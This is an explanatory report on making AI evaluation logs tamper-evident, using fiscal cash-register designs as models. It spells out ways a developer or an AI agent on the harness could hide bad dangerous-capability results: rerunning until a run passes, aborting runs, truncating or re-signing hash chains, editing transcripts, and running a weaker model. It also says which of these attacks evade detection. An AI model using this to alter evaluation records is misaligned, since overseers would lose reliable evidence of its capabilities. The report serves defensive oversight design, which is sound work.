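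A developer could secretly do practice runs before filing a plan, and might find a prompt or time limit that reliably makes the model do worse. Practice runs alone would not change the odds, because a fresh run under the filed plan would still have a 13% chance of falling at or below the threshold.

In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose a remedy for this kind of tuning. Researchers file their plan and then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards, which they could not have used for rehearsals. Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two questions with known answers, one about peer reviews and the other about food diaries. The first was how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. They took the answer to be none because the reviews predate public chatbots. They looked for combinations of model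 and settings that gave a false answer, then tried the same settings on the next model. The false result disappeared in 73.9% of cases for the peer reviews and 72.7% for the food diaries. When they preregistered the experiment themselves, six of the seven misleading configurations failed to reproduce the false result on the next model.

A developer testing its own model cannot wait for another developer's model. It could file the plan before training ends, but it would already have earlier snapshots to rehearse on. Settings that produce misleading results probably carry over from a snapshot to the finished model more often than from one release to another, so filing early would protect less here than it did in the experiment.

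### Numbering runs and logging requests

A developer could also file a plan for one run, carry it out ten times and submit the best result. To prevent this, an outside register could issue a number before each run. The harness would send the register a fingerprint of the plan, the model's identifier, the name of the task set and a label such as "development" or "evidence". The register would return the next number in the sequence, which the harness would write at the top of the log. When the run ended, the developer would report whether it had finished or aborted and send a fingerprint of the log. If a number stayed open past its deadline, the register's operator would ask the developer for an explanation, much as Revenu Québec expects a summary even for a month without sales.

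Some researchers already keep such records themselves. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), a study of how evaluation choices affect rankings, reports 147 logged amendments to its plan and four defective launches that were halted and redone. This disclosure is unusually candid, but a developer with something to hide could leave a launch out of its own list. An outside register would at least stop the developer from renumbering the remaining runs to hide the gap, as some till software did with receipts.

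A developer could still start a run without asking for a number, just as a waiter can take cash without ringing up the sale. The harness's log may not show this, because an engineer can switch it off or write another harness. The developer would therefore also need to log requests at the servers that run the model, which every question must pass through whichever harness sent it. For each request, the server would record the time, the model, any run number, and fingerprints of the question and answer. An auditor could then look for test questions among the requests that had no run number.

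That search would be easy to defeat if it relied only on fingerprints, because changing one word of a question changes its fingerprint. The auditor would need to search the text itself, perhaps on the developer's premises. This would raise privacy problems on servers that also handle the public's requests, so the developer might have to run evaluations on separate machines. A developer could also copy the model to a server that keeps no log. An auditor would have to check for that in other ways, such as comparing the register with the developer's computing use.

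### Development runs and evidence

Engineers can abort a run for a good reason, such as a simulated computer crashing, or because the first 60 answers look bad. If only finished runs enter the record, engineers can select for higher scores by stopping bad runs early. The register should keep aborted runs, along with the reason for stopping, the number of tasks completed and any partial score that staff had seen.

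Exploratory runs are harder to regulate because there are so many of them. An engineer fixing a harness may start one after every change, and writing a plan for each would slow the work badly. *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, notes that preregistration can increase stress and lengthen projects, although researchers generally recommend it. The paper also notes that AI research venues do not require it.

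Most of the extra work is writing plans. The harness can request a number and record the settings automatically, so a developer could register every run and write full plans only for those it intends to use as evidence. A run would count as evidence only if the developer had filed its plan before the run started. Engineers could still explore freely, but they could not relabel a development run as evidence after seeing a good score.

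*Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a system for generating personalised content, applied a similar rule on a small scale. It used previously examined cases only for diagnosis. It fixed the formal test set and scoring rules in advance, capped the number of changes to the system and kept every failed attempt. The researchers could not tune a later version on the formal test set after seeing it and then present the result as independent evidence.

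In tests for dangerous abilities, a development run could not support a claim that a model is safe, but a worrying result should still count against that claim. Otherwise a developer could discover a dangerous ability while exploring and leave it out of the safety case because nobody had filed a plan. An authority should also treat any run of the full task set on a model close to release as evidence, however the developer labeled the run.

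Such a rule might discourage engineers from testing for dangerous abilities at all, because the results could only make trouble for their employer. An authority could reduce this risk by responding to a worrying development run with a registered repeat of the test instead of a penalty. It would also have to require some tests, so that a developer could not avoid bad results by not testing.

### Who could hold the outside copy

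These controls still depend on records that the developer's own machines produce. An evaluation has no customer to keep a receipt, so an authority would have to appoint someone outside the developer to hold a copy of the records.

An outside auditor has the clearest reason to want a complete record. But full transcripts of weapons tests are dangerous to pass around, and developers will not want to share details of unreleased models. The auditor could keep only fingerprints of the transcripts and read the originals at the developer's offices. The fingerprints would reveal a later change to a transcript, but the auditor would have no fingerprint for a run the developer never declared.

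The owner of a benchmark can do more about undeclared runs if it keeps the questions secret. A developer would then have to request questions for each run, and the request would serve as a receipt. Each run needs new questions, because a developer could reuse old ones privately. Writing enough new questions of equal difficulty is expensive. The owner must also be willing to disclose what it knows. LMArena had its own copy of Meta's private results but let Meta publish only the variant it preferred.

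A cloud provider can record when a developer used its computers and how heavily, but it may not know whether the work was an evaluation. It also has a commercial reason to keep a large customer happy. Google develops models and runs its own cloud, so for Google's models the provider would not be an outsider.

An authority could divide the job of recording runs among three parties. The register would issue a number for each run, the benchmark owner would release new questions only in exchange for a run number, and the auditor would hold the fingerprints of the logs. A developer would need help from the benchmark owner or the register to hide a run on those questions. It could still hide runs on tasks its own staff wrote.

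## Signing and chaining the evaluation record

After a run is logged, someone could still edit or delete the entry, or replace the whole log. A cash register's journal has the same weakness. In Austria, cash registers address it by signing each sale and linking it to the previous one, and the published Austrian format is detailed enough to adapt for AI evaluations.

### How an Austrian till signs a sale

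The Austrian Federal Ministry of Finance's *Cash Register Security Regulation* (2015) sets the rules, and its annex, *Detailed Specifications*, specifies the data format. Cash registers have needed the security device since 1 April 2017, according to the ministry's guide, *Security Device in Cash Registers*.

The owner buys a signature creation unit, which signs data with a secret key, from a certified provider. The owner then registers the unit and the till on FinanzOnline, the tax authority's online service, and gives the authority a separate key for decrypting one part of each receipt. fiskaltrust's *Cash Register Integration*, a manual from a supplier of signing software, lists what happens at each sale:

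1. The till gives the sale the next number in its sequence.
2. It adds the amount to a turnover counter, which keeps a running total of all sales.
3. It encrypts the counter with AES-256, a standard cipher that uses the same key to lock and unlock data.
4. The signature unit signs the till's identifier, the receipt number, the date and time, the amounts at each tax rate, the encrypted counter, the serial number of the signing certificate and a link to the previous receipt.
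5. The till turns these fields and the signature into a machine-readable code, normally a QR code, which it prints on the receipt and saves in the journal.

The till links each receipt to the previous one by hashing the previous receipt's signed data and signature, then keeping the first 8 of the hash's 32 bytes. The shorter link helps fit everything into a small printed code. An evaluation log has no such limit and could keep all 32 bytes.

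The first receipt has no predecessor, so the till hashes its own identifier instead. This "start receipt" records a sale of zero euros and ties the chain to one registered till. The owner must check that the start receipt's signature and encrypted counter are correct before using the till, and must validate the receipt through FinanzOnline.

Encrypting the counter keeps the shop's turnover private. Customers take the counter away on their receipts, so a competitor who could read it could buy two coffees a week apart and work out that week's turnover. The cipher hides the counter by combining it with a stream of random-looking bits. The till calculates the stream's starting point from its own identifier and the receipt number, so each receipt gets a different stream. The annex forbids reusing a starting point with the same key, because anyone who compared two counters hidden by the same stream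 could learn something about both.

The till also signs training entries and cancellations, adds them to the chain, and labels them on the receipt. Training entries do not change the turnover counter.

### What two receipts reveal

Suppose a tax inspector buys lunch on Monday and receives receipt number 840. The authority decrypts its turnover counter and finds 12,400 euros. On Friday a colleague receives receipt number 1,015, with a counter of 15,900 euros. The till updates the counter before encrypting it, so each figure includes its own sale. Receipts 841 to 1,015 must therefore add up to

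15,900 − 12,400 = 3,500 euros

after cancellations and without training entries. If the journal shows only 2,900 euros for those receipts, 600 euros are missing. The owner cannot repair the difference by renumbering the sales or signing them again, because the inspectors already have both receipts.

The link on Friday's receipt would also expose the deletion, since it depends on every earlier entry, but the inspectors need the journal to check it. They can still use the counter if the owner says that a crashed hard drive destroyed the journal. It would show them that the shop's turnover between the two receipts was 3,500 euros, though not what the shop had sold.

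The Danish Tax Authority's *Requirements and guidelines for implementing digital signatures in Digital Cash Register Systems* (2023) also specifies chained signatures, but the signed fields include no running total. If a Danish till's journal disappeared, two surviving receipts would show two sales and their numbers, but not the turnover between them. A newly installed Danish till begins its chain with a plain zero, whereas an Austrian one begins with its own identifier.

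Austrian inspectors can ask the owner to ring up a sale of zero euros and hand over the receipt, which gives them the latest number, counter and link. They can then demand the journal for any period and compare it with receipts collected earlier. The till also makes a signed zero receipt at the end of each month to record the counter. The December receipt closes the year, and the owner must validate it through FinanzOnline. Businesses keep these records for seven years.

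### The fields of an evaluation record

A developer could sign a similar set of fields for each run. The weights in the table are the numbers that make up a trained model, and the system prompt is the standing instruction the model receives before each task.

| Signed field | What an auditor could detect |
|---|---|
| Log identifier, run number, date and time | A run moved to another log or date |
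| Label and status | A development run relabelled as evidence, or an aborted run presented as finished |
| Fingerprint of the weights | A record reassigned to another variant of the model |
| System prompt | Different instructions from those in the plan |
| Harness version | A change of tools or time limits |
| Fingerprint of the task set | Missing, added or reworded tasks |
| Sampling settings, such as randomness and maximum answer length | Answers cut short or generated differently |
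| Fingerprint of the transcripts | Answers edited after the run |
| Grader version, marks and score | A more lenient grader, or altered marks |
| Cumulative run and sample counters | Runs or samples missing from the log |
| Link to the previous record | A change to any earlier record |

The signature protects only what is on the list. If the record left out the time limit, for example, an engineer could later misreport it without invalidating the signature. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) formalizes this by requiring that any two different events differ in at least one hashed field.

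Kao's design reduces every field to a fingerprint of the same length, so a record takes up the same space whether the transcript runs to ten words or ten million. It also hides the transcript's length. The link after record number j is

link(j) = H(link(j − 1), record(j))

where H is the hash function. Kao proves that nobody can feasibly make one record fit two different events, forge a signed record without the key, or build two different chains that end in the same link. These proofs assume that the cheat does not have the signing key. A developer that has the key could sign two different chains with different endings, and nothing in the mathematics would tell an auditor which was the original.

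A fingerprint keeps a long transcript private, but an outsider could uncover a very short answer, such as "bathtub", by guessing it, hashing the guess and checking whether the fingerprints match. The harness can prevent this by adding a random number to each transcript before hashing it and keeping that number for the auditor.

An evaluation can take days, unlike a sale, which takes seconds. The harness should therefore sign one record before the first task, with the settings and the new run count, and another when the run ends, with the transcripts, the scores and the new sample count. An opening record without a closing one would show that a run had stopped early.

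The signing equipment may also fail during a run. When this happens to an Austrian till, it prints a notice of the failure in place of the signature. Once the equipment works again, the till signs a zero receipt that brings the unsigned sales back into the chain. Owners must report outages of more than 48 hours. A harness could handle failures the same way, but the auditor should give less weight to results from the unsigned period, since the developer could have altered them before the chain resumed.

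Published scores could serve some of the same purpose as customers' receipts. A developer could print the signed counters beside the main results in each system card. If the March card showed 1,240 runs and 310,000 samples, and the June card showed 1,275 runs and 322,500 samples, the log would have to contain 35 runs and 12,500 samples between the two cards. If the developer did not want competitors to see how much testing it did, it could encrypt the counters, as Austrian tills do, and give the auditor the key.

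### Four attacks on a chain of four runs

Suppose the developer from the earlier example runs its evaluation four times. It must add safeguards if its model solves more than 15 of 100 dangerous tasks. We use the same toy rule as for the café, multiplying the previous fingerprint by 7, adding the number of tasks solved and keeping the last two digits. For the first run, we use the log's identifier, 5, as the previous fingerprint. A real fingerprint would cover every field, not just the number of tasks solved.

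| Run | Tasks solved | Samples so far | Link to previous record | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 100 | 5 | 54 |
| 2 | 14 | 200 | 54 | 92 |
| 3 | 22 | 300 | 92 | 66 |
| 4 | 21 | 400 | 66 | 83 |

Suppose someone who can edit the log but does not have the signing key changes the third result from 22 to 12. The signature on that record no longer matches its contents. The record's fingerprint also changes from 66 to 56, but the fourth record still contains a signed link to 66. The auditor can see both mismatches from the log alone.

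If the same person deletes the third record instead, the three remaining signatures are all valid, so an auditor who checked only signatures would miss the deletion. The other fields reveal it, because the fourth record links to fingerprint 66 but the record now before it has fingerprint 92, and the sample counter jumps from 200 to 400.

Cutting off the last two records is more effective. The log now ends with run 2, whose score of 14 is below the threshold. The remaining signatures and links are valid, and the counters correctly show two runs and 200 samples, so an auditor can't tell from the log alone that it was ever longer.

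The key holder can go further and delete the third run, make the fourth run the new third, correct the counters and sign again. The fingerprints are now 54, 92 and 65, and this log also passes every check.

An outsider who had noted either the final fingerprint, 83, or just the number of runs, four, would catch both of these last attacks. The fingerprint is better to keep because if the key holder changed the 22 to a 12 and signed the last two records again, there would still be four runs and 400 samples, but the final fingerprint would be 13 instead of 83.

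Detection also depends on when the outsider last looked. Someone who noted 92 after the second run, and nothing since, would miss all of these changes. Germany tries to keep signing keys out of shopkeepers' reach with a security module. Doing the same with the developer's key would prevent the second signing but would not restore entries deleted from the end of the record.

### Checking a long log

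An auditor using a hash chain can check an entry against a later fingerprint only by following every link in between. This is easy for a few thousand runs, whose links would take up well under a megabyte, but slow if the developer also logs every request to its model servers.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) solves this with a Merkle tree, which combines the entries' fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one fingerprint is left. This last fingerprint, called the root, changes if any entry changes.

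In a toy example with the same four scores, the rule is now to multiply the left number by 7, add the right one and keep the last two digits. Runs 1 and 2, with scores of 19 and 14, give 47. Runs 3 and 4, with 22 and 21, give 75. Combining 47 and 75 gives a root of 04.

Suppose an auditor holds the root and wants to know whether the 22 is in the log. The developer supplies two more numbers, 21 and 47. The auditor combines 22 and 21 to get 75, then 47 and 75 to get 04, which matches the root. The auditor does not need the results of runs 1 and 2. This is a membership proof, also called an inclusion proof.

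The auditor may also want to check whether a longer log preserves an older one. After two runs the root was 47. The developer supplies 75, the auditor combines 47 with 75, and the result is again 04, so the old log is the unchanged beginning of the new one. Crosby and Wallach call this an incremental proof, and later documents call it a consistency proof.

Doubling the log adds only about one hash to a membership proof. In a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach needed about 3 kilobytes to prove that a randomly chosen event was present, while a hash chain would have needed about 800 megabytes. Their prototype added 1,750 events per second on a single processor core in 2009, so speed should not be an obstacle for evaluation logs.

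They also found a way to prove that a list of search results is complete. Each branch of the tree can carry a summary of the entries below it, such as the largest bank payment. An auditor searching for payments above a certain amount can then skip any branch whose largest payment is below that amount. A developer could store the highest evaluation score in the same way, and an auditor could request every run above the danger threshold, with proof that the developer had left none out. The proof would cover only runs in the log, and would be reliable only if their scores were recorded correctly.

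Crosby and Wallach assumed that the log's operator might be dishonest, but that the people sending events to it would follow the rules at the time they sent them. Those people would pass each new root to auditors, at least one of whom had to be honest. In an AI company, the same organisation sends the events and keeps the log, so an outsider has to collect the roots directly and often. If the operator knows that nobody will check a particular root, it can tamper with the events that root covers.

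### Public logs and independent witnesses

Nordberg (2014) pointed out in *Auditable logs?*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, that the best-known use of these trees is Certificate Transparency. A certificate is used to verify a website's identity, and a false one can help a criminal impersonate a bank. Under Certificate Transparency, the organisations that issue certificates submit them to transparency logs, which are append-only lists that outsiders can check. The log operator returns a signed receipt for each certificate.

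An authority could copy this by refusing to consider any evaluation result without a receipt. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, similarly advise users not to accept signed statements for which they cannot find a receipt. But the incentive is weaker for evaluations. An issuer wants people to use its certificates, so it has a reason to log them all. A developer doesn't want to use a bad result, so refusing unlogged results would not make it log that one.

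Even a public log could mislead if its operator showed different versions to different people. A developer might show a regulator all four runs and show customers a log that stopped after two, and each version would be internally consistent. For this reason, transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* lists global consistency (everyone sees the same data) as a separate property from being append-only.

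A witness is an independent party that remembers the last root it accepted. When the operator presents a new root, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs only if the new log extends the old one. Users can require signatures from several witnesses before trusting the log, as the specification *tlog cosignature* suggests. To maintain two versions of the log, the developer would then have to deceive or recruit enough of those witnesses.

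In June 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published the architecture by Birkholz and colleagues as a Proposed Standard. It covers signed statements about software and other products, and lists falsified test results among the threats to software. If a statement is too large or sensitive to send to the log, its author can register only a hash, which would suit the transcripts of weapons tests. A companion Proposed Standard, *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026), defines a common format for inclusion and consistency proofs.

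The closest design to a log that an AI developer keeps on its own computers is still a draft. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026) proposes that the operator keep all entries private and send witnesses only a signed "checkpoint" containing the log's current size and root and those from the previous checkpoint. Mih submitted it to the IETF on 31 August 2026 as an individual Internet-Draft, a working document without the IETF's endorsement, and it expires on 4 March 2027. Its proofs rely on another individual draft, *COSE Receipts for MMRs* (Bryce, 2025), which Bryce updated in June 2026.

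Under Mih's rules, an operator that publishes checkpoints must declare the longest interval it will leave between them. A missing checkpoint is therefore a warning, like a missing monthly summary in Quebec. A witness must refuse any checkpoint that does not extend the last one and treat the failure as evidence of tampering. A witness run by the operator does not count. Someone who stole the signing key could add new false entries but could not rewrite anything the witnesses had already seen.

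The interval between checkpoints is a weakness for evaluations. If a developer sends a checkpoint every midnight and a run finishes at ten in the morning, staff have fourteen hours to look at the score, delete the run and sign the day's records again. A shorter interval helps, but it is better to have a witness accept the opening record before the harness sends the first task, so that nobody can erase the run after seeing the score. The outside register that issues run numbers could do this.

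Mih also acknowledges that checkpoints cannot show that the operator keeps only one log, or that every record went into it. *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026), a proposal for recording the decisions of AI systems, promises proof that auditors have received "all records, not just a selected subset", but Merkle proofs and sequence numbers can establish that only for records that entered the log. The proposal is an individual, informational Internet-Draft from July 2026 that expires on 22 January 2027, and it excludes model evaluation from its scope.

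Kamimura also suggests that a log's operator regularly publish the log's root somewhere the operator doesn't control, such as a timestamping service. A developer and a log operator working together could then no longer rebuild the history without contradicting a published root.

### False entries in a valid chain

Signatures and witnesses preserve whatever the developer entered, including mistakes and lies. If a waiter charges 12 euros for lunch but rings up 2, an Austrian till will sign that amount, add it to the counter and link it to the next sale. Every later check will succeed, and only the customer's receipt might expose the fraud.

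A harness could likewise write the released model's fingerprint in the log while sending the tasks to a weaker model. The signature would show who made the claim, but proof that the named weights ran would have to come from elsewhere. A signed and witnessed log can also contain honest errors, leaving what Mih describes as "a perfectly witnessed set of false records". OpenAI's misconfigured HealthBench runs would have passed through such a log without any warning, because nobody altered them afterwards.

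The log can still make a false entry riskier for the developer, who cannot replace it unnoticed and has to add any correction as a new record alongside the old one. An auditor who finds that the weights, the grader or the marks were wrong can see who signed the original record, how long it went uncorrected, and which published scores depended on it.

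## Keeping the signing key and the records out of the developer's hands

Anyone who controls a signing key can rewrite a log and sign the new version, so an authority has to decide who should hold the key, who makes the signing device and where the full records stay. Quebec, Sweden, Belgium and Germany made different choices for tills, and Quebec has since abandoned its first design.

### Quebec's sealed box and its online replacement

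Quebec's first device, the sales recording module (SRM), was a small computer connected to the till and the receipt printer. AAEON manufactured it, and IBM Canada closed it with a numbered seal meant to reveal break-in attempts, according to Revenu Québec's *SRM User Guide* (2010). The till sent each transaction to the SRM, which stored the details in secure memory and had the printer add a bar code to the customer's bill.

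The bills carried a digital signature along with the bar code. According to Revenu Québec's *Présentation du projet Facturation obligatoire dans le secteur de la restauration* (2013), inspectors scanned bills with a handheld computer that checked the signature, and the agency kept the contents. On a full inspection, the software checked that every bill in the agency's files was still in the SRM and unaltered. The full record stayed in the restaurant, while the agency held a sample of it. Revenu Québec invested CAD 34.4 million in the project between 2008 and 2012, and about 31,000 SRMs went into 18,000 establishments.

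The boxes became difficult to maintain as they aged. The agency found it hard to update their software because they had no internet connection, and when a component became unavailable, it had to find a substitute and adapt the design. According to Revenu Québec's *Analyse d'impact réglementaire* (2024), the security certificates in about 32,000 SRMs, some 80% of those in use, were due to expire on 19 August 2025. An SRM with an expired certificate would not restart, so a power cut would put it out of service.

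In the replacement, WEB-SRM, the restaurant's certified till software sends each transaction to a cloud environment, which checks and stores it before passing it to the agency. Some tills connect through a remote server, and Revenu Québec's *Information for SRS Developers* requires the server's administrator to obtain an authorisation code and a digital certificate that identifies the owner of its key. This key is no longer in a sealed box, and it may be controlled by a till supplier. Suppliers often helped with the old frauds, but misusing the key cannot remove a sale that the agency has already received. Supplier control would be worrying if the restaurant still had the only full record.

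Restaurants had until 1 June 2025 to switch. By November 2024, Revenu Québec was offering some of them three more months, according to its *Planifiez l'installation d'un SEV certifié* (2024). Its *Summary of the Exemption Granted by the Minister Respecting Restaurant Establishments* (2025) confirms that the exemption ended on 31 August 2025 at the latest. Most of the old certificates had expired twelve days earlier, so a restaurant that used the whole extension risked losing its SRM in a power cut. It had to keep a backup copy of the SRM's data from 31 May.

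Revenu Québec estimated that the change would cost restaurants CAD 87.55 million at first and save them CAD 73.6 million. Most of the saving, CAD 64 million, came from not having to buy new SRMs when the certificates expired. About 35% of restaurants already had compatible equipment and needed only a software update. The other 65% would each have to spend about CAD 6,000, including CAD 1,200 for a year's software subscription.

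The subscriptions may cost more than that. FCEI (2024), a lobby group for small businesses, told Quebec's finance minister that several members were paying CAD 150 to 250 a month for support and updates, or up to CAD 3,000 a year, to give the agency the same information as before. These figures come from members' complaints, not a survey. The agency had also argued that till suppliers were moving to subscriptions anyway, but a restaurant legally required to use certified software can't easily refuse a new fee.

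### Sweden's secret keys

In Sweden, a control unit attached to the till stores the details of each sale and generates a code, which the till keeps in its journal. Only the tax agency, Skatteverket, can read the stored data or check the codes. The agency gives the manufacturer a master key, and the manufacturer generates a separate key for each unit, according to the government bill *Slopad återkommande teknisk kontroll av kassaregister* (Regeringen, 2009). The shopkeeper never receives the key, but a manufacturer that kept a copy could help a customer forge records with valid codes.

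This secrecy would also have kept independent inspectors from checking the codes. An earlier law would have required an accredited inspector to examine every till once a year from 2010. Without the software or the keys, the inspectors could have done little more than see whether the sealing tape was intact, at a time the shopkeeper chose. The government dropped the inspections before they began and expected this to save businesses at least half a billion kronor a year. It acknowledged that someone could crack a control unit, but thought the time, cost and risk of detection would deter a dishonest owner.

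The unit must have room for at least five years of data, and nobody empties it when it is full. An owner who fills it sooner must treat it as broken and buy another. The owner must then keep the old unit in Sweden for at least 12 months, as Skatteverket's *Svar på vanliga frågor* explains. The same applies when a business closes, so an owner cannot get rid of records by replacing the till or closing the business.

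Shops can use an online control system instead. Skatteverket's (2020) rules for it require a control program that passes the details of each receipt to a signing module and sends the records to a control server. If the signing module shares a computer with the till software, the computer must keep the two apart in memory and start only software signed by the manufacturer. Seals on such computers must withstand temperatures from -30 to 110 degrees Celsius and identify who applied them. Only the manufacturer or a repairer it has authorised may break them, and the manufacturer must keep a register of repairs.

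At least once an hour, the server also challenges each till and its signing module:

1. The server sends a random number.
2. The control program adds the time, the till's number and the current values of its transaction, receipt and sales counters.
3. The signing module signs all of this.
4. If the server rejects the answer, the control program stops using that signing key.

The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer. The counters show how many transactions the server should expect, even if some records have not arrived yet.

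The system's signatures use HMAC, in which the same secret key both creates and checks a code, so anyone who can verify a record can also forge one. If an auditor checked AI evaluation logs this way, a developer accused of altering a log could claim that the auditor had done it. Signatures that the auditor checks with a public key avoid this problem.

According to Skatteverket, Swedish tills must still have a control unit or a control system, and from 1 January 2027 any till with a journal memory must be able to export its entries as XML, a standard text format. The rules may change further. In March 2026, Skatteverket's *Utredning om en översyn av reglerna om kassaregister* proposed a review because payments have become more digital and international since the rules began.

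### Belgium's card and Germany's module

In Belgium, restaurants connect the till to a data controller, which contains a separate smart card issued by the tax authority. The controller passes each ticket to the card for signing. The key stays on the card, so the controller's manufacturer cannot sign a false ticket, even though it knows every detail of the controller's design.

Germany has required electronic tills to have a certified security device since 2020. Private companies make the devices, and the Federal Office for Information Security certifies them. The signing module can be a chip in the shop or a provider's online service. Tills must also export their records in a standard format, so inspectors do not have to learn each manufacturer's own.

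The first German certificate came only in December 2019, a few weeks before the legal deadline. The finance ministry tolerated tills without the device until the end of September 2020, and most federal states let businesses that had ordered one wait until March 2021. Since 2025, businesses have also had to report their tills to the tax office electronically.

| Design | Who makes it | Where the signing key is | Where the full records are | Status |
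|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec's SRM | AAEON, with IBM Canada's seal | In the sealed box | In the box | Ended in August 2025 |
| Quebec's WEB-SRM | Developers of certified till software | With the till software or its server | With the tax agency | Compulsory |
| Sweden's control unit | Private manufacturers | In the unit; the manufacturer generated it | In the unit | In use; the agency wants a review |
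| Belgium's data controller | Private manufacturers, with the tax authority's card | On the card | On the premises | In use |
| Germany's security module | Private manufacturers with a state certificate | In the module | On the premises or with a provider | In use |

### From the end of the day to the moment of sale

Older fiscal tills sealed only the day's totals, when the owner printed the Z report. An owner who deleted sales before printing it could therefore seal a false total. The OECD recommends recording and securing each sale as it happens and storing the data separately from the till. The data can then go to the tax authority at once, or in batches at the end of the day or month. Batches suit places with poor connections and may be easier for the authority to handle.

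Under WEB-SRM, the till must send a transaction to Revenu Québec as soon as its details are known, according to the agency's *Sending Prescribed Information*. If a waiter starts entering an order and abandons it, the till must still send what the waiter entered. Any change to a transaction must also reach the agency before the customer gets the bill.

An evaluation that signs its transcripts only when the run ends has the same weakness as the Z report. Suppose the developer from the earlier example, which must add safeguards if its model solves more than 15 tasks, starts a run that takes three days. On the second evening, an engineer sees that the model has solved 16. The engineer could change one of the finished transcripts to show a failure, and the closing signature would cover the altered version. The harness can prevent this by sending a fingerprint of each answer to the signing device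 as soon as the model gives it, before anyone has graded it.

This makes the harness dependent on its connection. A restaurant in Quebec that loses contact with WEB-SRM can keep serving. The till stores the transactions, prints "PROBLÈME DE COMMUNICATION" on the bills and must send the data within 48 hours. According to Skatteverket's (2020) consultation on the rules, only one of the two versions of Sweden's control system allows tills to record sales while the server is out of reach.

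The stricter version suits evaluations better because most test runs can pause between tasks, while a restaurant has to keep serving customers. If a run can't pause, for instance because the model is halfway through a long task on a simulated network, the harness could finish that task, store the fingerprint and mark the result as delayed. A 48-hour limit would be too long, since many runs would be over before the outsider received anything.

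### Four places for an evaluation key

The simplest arrangement is for the developer's own security team to hold the key. This would stop an engineer, or an AI agent working on the harness, from editing a log undetected, but it would not stop management, which employs both the engineer and the security team.

An outside auditor could instead place a hardware security module in the developer's data centre. This tamper-resistant device signs data without releasing its key. The auditor would seal it and, as in Belgium, set up the key so that neither the manufacturer nor the developer ever learned it. The module should also keep a count of runs that nobody could lower or reset. If the developer deleted the last two of four runs from the log, the log would end at run two, but the module would still report four at the next challenge.

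The developer might claim that the module broke and ask for a new one with a fresh count, so the auditor should keep the old module, as Swedish shopkeepers do, and note its last reported number. The auditor should also renew certificates well before they expire. Otherwise a developer might have to stop testing just before a release, or release a model based on unsigned results.

Sweden's argument that cracking the device isn't worth the trouble is weaker for AI evaluations. A restaurant owner who cracked it would gain only some unpaid tax. An AI developer perhaps has a whole product launch at stake, and it has security engineers and models that can look for flaws. The auditor therefore has to inspect the seal, and the module should report to a server outside the company.

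A cloud provider could hold the key and sign records as they arrive. It already runs secure data centres, so this would be cheap to set up. But its conflict of interest would weaken it as a signer, as it does as a record-keeper.

A regulator could run the signing service, much as Revenu Québec runs WEB-SRM. This would put the key furthest from the developer, but one failure could delay testing at every company, and intruders would have a single target. The regulator would also have to maintain the service for years. Revenu Québec was solely responsible for the SRM's software and needed three versions of the device between 2010 and 2019. The last version cost it CAD 1 million.

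The table lists who would have to cooperate to rewrite a log and sign it again, assuming no outsider has kept a fingerprint of the original.

| Who holds the key | Who would have to collude | Other way to get a false signature |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's security team | Evaluation staff and the security team, both inside the company | An order from management |
| Hardware module under the auditor's seal | Developer and auditor | Cracking the module and hiding the damage |
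| Cloud provider | Developer and provider; nobody outside if the developer owns the cloud | Breaking into the provider's systems |
| Regulator's service | Developer and an official with access to the key | Breaking into the regulator's systems |

None of these arrangements stops the developer from submitting a false transcript. Trusted execution environments, which run code in a protected area of a processor that the operator cannot reach, are meant to address this.

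### What the transcripts contain

Tax agencies can collect every restaurant bill because a list of dishes and prices is not very sensitive. Evaluation transcripts can contain three kinds of material that make copying them risky.

Some of the material in the records is commercially valuable. A transcript may reveal what an unreleased model can do, how the developer prompts it and which tools it uses. A competitor could also learn something from a long record of a model's reasoning. Contracts and penalties can limit this risk, as they do when financial auditors read a company's accounts.

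Personal data are harder to handle because people may have a right to deletion. OpenAI's replay of its staff's coding tasks, for example, used real work, which could include names, messages or private code. Storing such transcripts in a log that nobody may erase would conflict with that right, so the developer could keep them outside the log and enter only a fingerprint of each, calculated with a secret random number. If someone had a right to deletion, the developer would destroy the transcript and the random number and add a signed note of the deletion to the log. The auditor would still see that the transcript had existed, but could no longer check its contents. A developer could abuse this to remove an unwelcome result, so the auditor should see the transcript, or at least confirm the legal request, before the deletion.

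Hazardous material requires the most caution. If a model correctly answers a test question about making a pathogen, the transcript contains instructions for making it. A successful cyber test may contain a working attack on software that people still use. Every extra copy increases the risk of theft, and an auditor without a secure facility may be less able than the developer to protect one.

To reduce the dangerous text that the auditor needs, the harness can separately fingerprint each transcript's task, model answer, tool commands, marks and settings. The developer can then show the auditor the marks and settings and prove that they belong to the signed record without revealing the answer. The auditor will still need to read some answers, since the marks may be wrong.

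### On site, in escrow or sent out

If the developer keeps the only copy of the transcripts, it can destroy them without anyone's help. Sweden and Belgium accept a similar risk by leaving records in the shop, although their inspectors know which device to look for. Fingerprints held by an outsider would expose a substituted transcript, but the developer could still destroy the transcripts and claim that a disk failed. An authority could discourage this by refusing to count any result whose transcripts are missing, and by treating missing transcripts from a dangerous-capability test as a bad result.

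Under an escrow arrangement, the developer sends encrypted transcripts to an independent company that stores them but cannot read them. The decryption key could be split among several parties through secret sharing, a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 42. We choose another number at random, say 5, and add it once for the auditor, twice for the escrow company and three times for the regulator:

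| Holder | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | 42 + 1 × 5 | 47 |
| Escrow company | 42 + 2 × 5 | 52 |
| Regulator | 42 + 3 × 5 | 57 |

The auditor and the escrow company can subtract 47 from 52 to find the random number, 5, then subtract 5 from 47 to recover the key. Any other pair can also recover the key. One holder alone cannot, because a share of 47 fits any key when the random number is unknown. Real systems use much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single share reveals nothing about the key. If one holder loses its share, the other two can still open the files.

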